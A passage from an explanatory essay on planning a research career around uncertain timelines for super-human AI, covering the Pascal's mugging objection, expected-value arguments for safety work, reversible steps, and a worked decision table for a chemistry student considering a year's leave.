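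Like Ord's advice to specialise, this argument suits a community better than a person with one career. But the student can make the calculation properly cautious by giving a very low score to any outcome that would leave her without a home or a visa. She can also count regret at having chosen badly, provided she counts it under both plans. Otherwise she may overlook the regret of a missed opportunity, which people find harder to picture than an obsolete thesis.

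### Tiny probabilities with huge stakes

Some people distrust the argument because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake can seem to justify anything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a huge reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely you think the promise is, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If the case for planning for super-human AI relied on this kind of reasoning, researchers could reasonably refuse to do it.

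The objection mostly fails as an argument against planning for AI's arrival, because Sutton, Ord and the expert panel all give at least a 10% chance of that arrival within about seven years. People insure their homes against fires that are far less likely. The objection still holds for someone who accepts the sceptic's estimate of less than 0.1%.

It has more force against careers that people choose to prevent a catastrophe, because one researcher is very unlikely to make the difference. Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths. Suppose that 10,000 people working on safety could together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would lower it by an average of one in a million, which would still save about 8,000 expected lives.

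That one in a million is a share of a larger effect, much as one vote is a share of an election result. People can use evidence to argue about that effect, but not about the mugger's promise. However, the one percentage point is a guess, and some safety work may achieve nothing or do harm. A researcher who finds this calculation unconvincing can ignore it but still has to plan, because a 10% chance of losing a livelihood or being beaten to a result is an ordinary risk.

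### Limiting the loss

Even without a better forecast, a researcher can limit the harm from being wrong, mainly by taking reversible steps first. A weekend project or a summer placement shows whether someone likes the new work, and little is lost if AI is slow to arrive. A leave of absence is a bigger commitment but keeps the old job open. Resigning a permanent post, or borrowing money on the theory that debts won't matter after AGI, is very hard to undo.

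Sohl-Dickstein's spare slides also suggest asking whether the effort on a project is reusable. A statistician who learns to evaluate AI models can use the same methods on clinical trials if the AI work dries up. (Keeping options open can go too far. Someone who spends five years being ready for anything may finish nothing.)

Reversible steps help only if the person notices when to reverse them. People are good at explaining away evidence once it arrives, so it is best to write down in advance what result, by what date, would change the plan. A useful sign is much more likely if super-human AI is coming soon than if it isn't. An AI proof of another famous theorem would be a poor sign, since people who expect a long wait now expect more of those too. Kapoor and Narayanan's test, in which AI agents attempt unpublished research and the original researchers judge the results, is better because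 it measures work that computers can't check.

The chemistry student could apply that test. Suppose the AI safety group will take her for 2027, with the option to stay on afterward, and her department will let her return. This adds two rows to her table.

| Choice | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected score at a one in three chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a year's leave, then stay in the job | 7 | 5 | 5.7 |
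| Take a year's leave, then return | 4 | 9 | 7.3 |

If she knew she would return, the year away would score 7.3, the same as never leaving. The advantage comes from being able to decide at the end of the year. She might base that decision on whether the original authors accept at least half of the agents' papers by December 2027. She guesses this has an 80% chance of happening if AI is coming early and a 10% chance if it isn't. If it happened, her probability of early arrival would rise from one in three to 80%, and she would stay in the job. If it didn't, the probability would fall to 10%, and she would go back.

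With that rule, the year's leave has an expected score of 7.9, better than either staying or leaving for good. With a weaker sign, which has a 60% chance of appearing if AI is early and a 20% chance if it is late, the score is only 7.4, so the leave is barely worth taking. If she thought early arrival had a 50% chance, the leave with the better sign would score 7.5, against 6.5 for leaving for good and 6.0 for staying. She therefore doesn't need to settle whether the chance is a third or a half. A student who puts it at about 10%, as Sutton does for 2030, should stay.

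The result depends much more on whether she can come back. If her supervisor might give the project to someone else, taking leave scores 7 instead of 9 if AI arrives late. That lowers the overall score for leave to 6.7, and she should stay in the degree. Before reading another forecast, she should ask the department to confirm in writing that it will hold her place and funding until January 2028.
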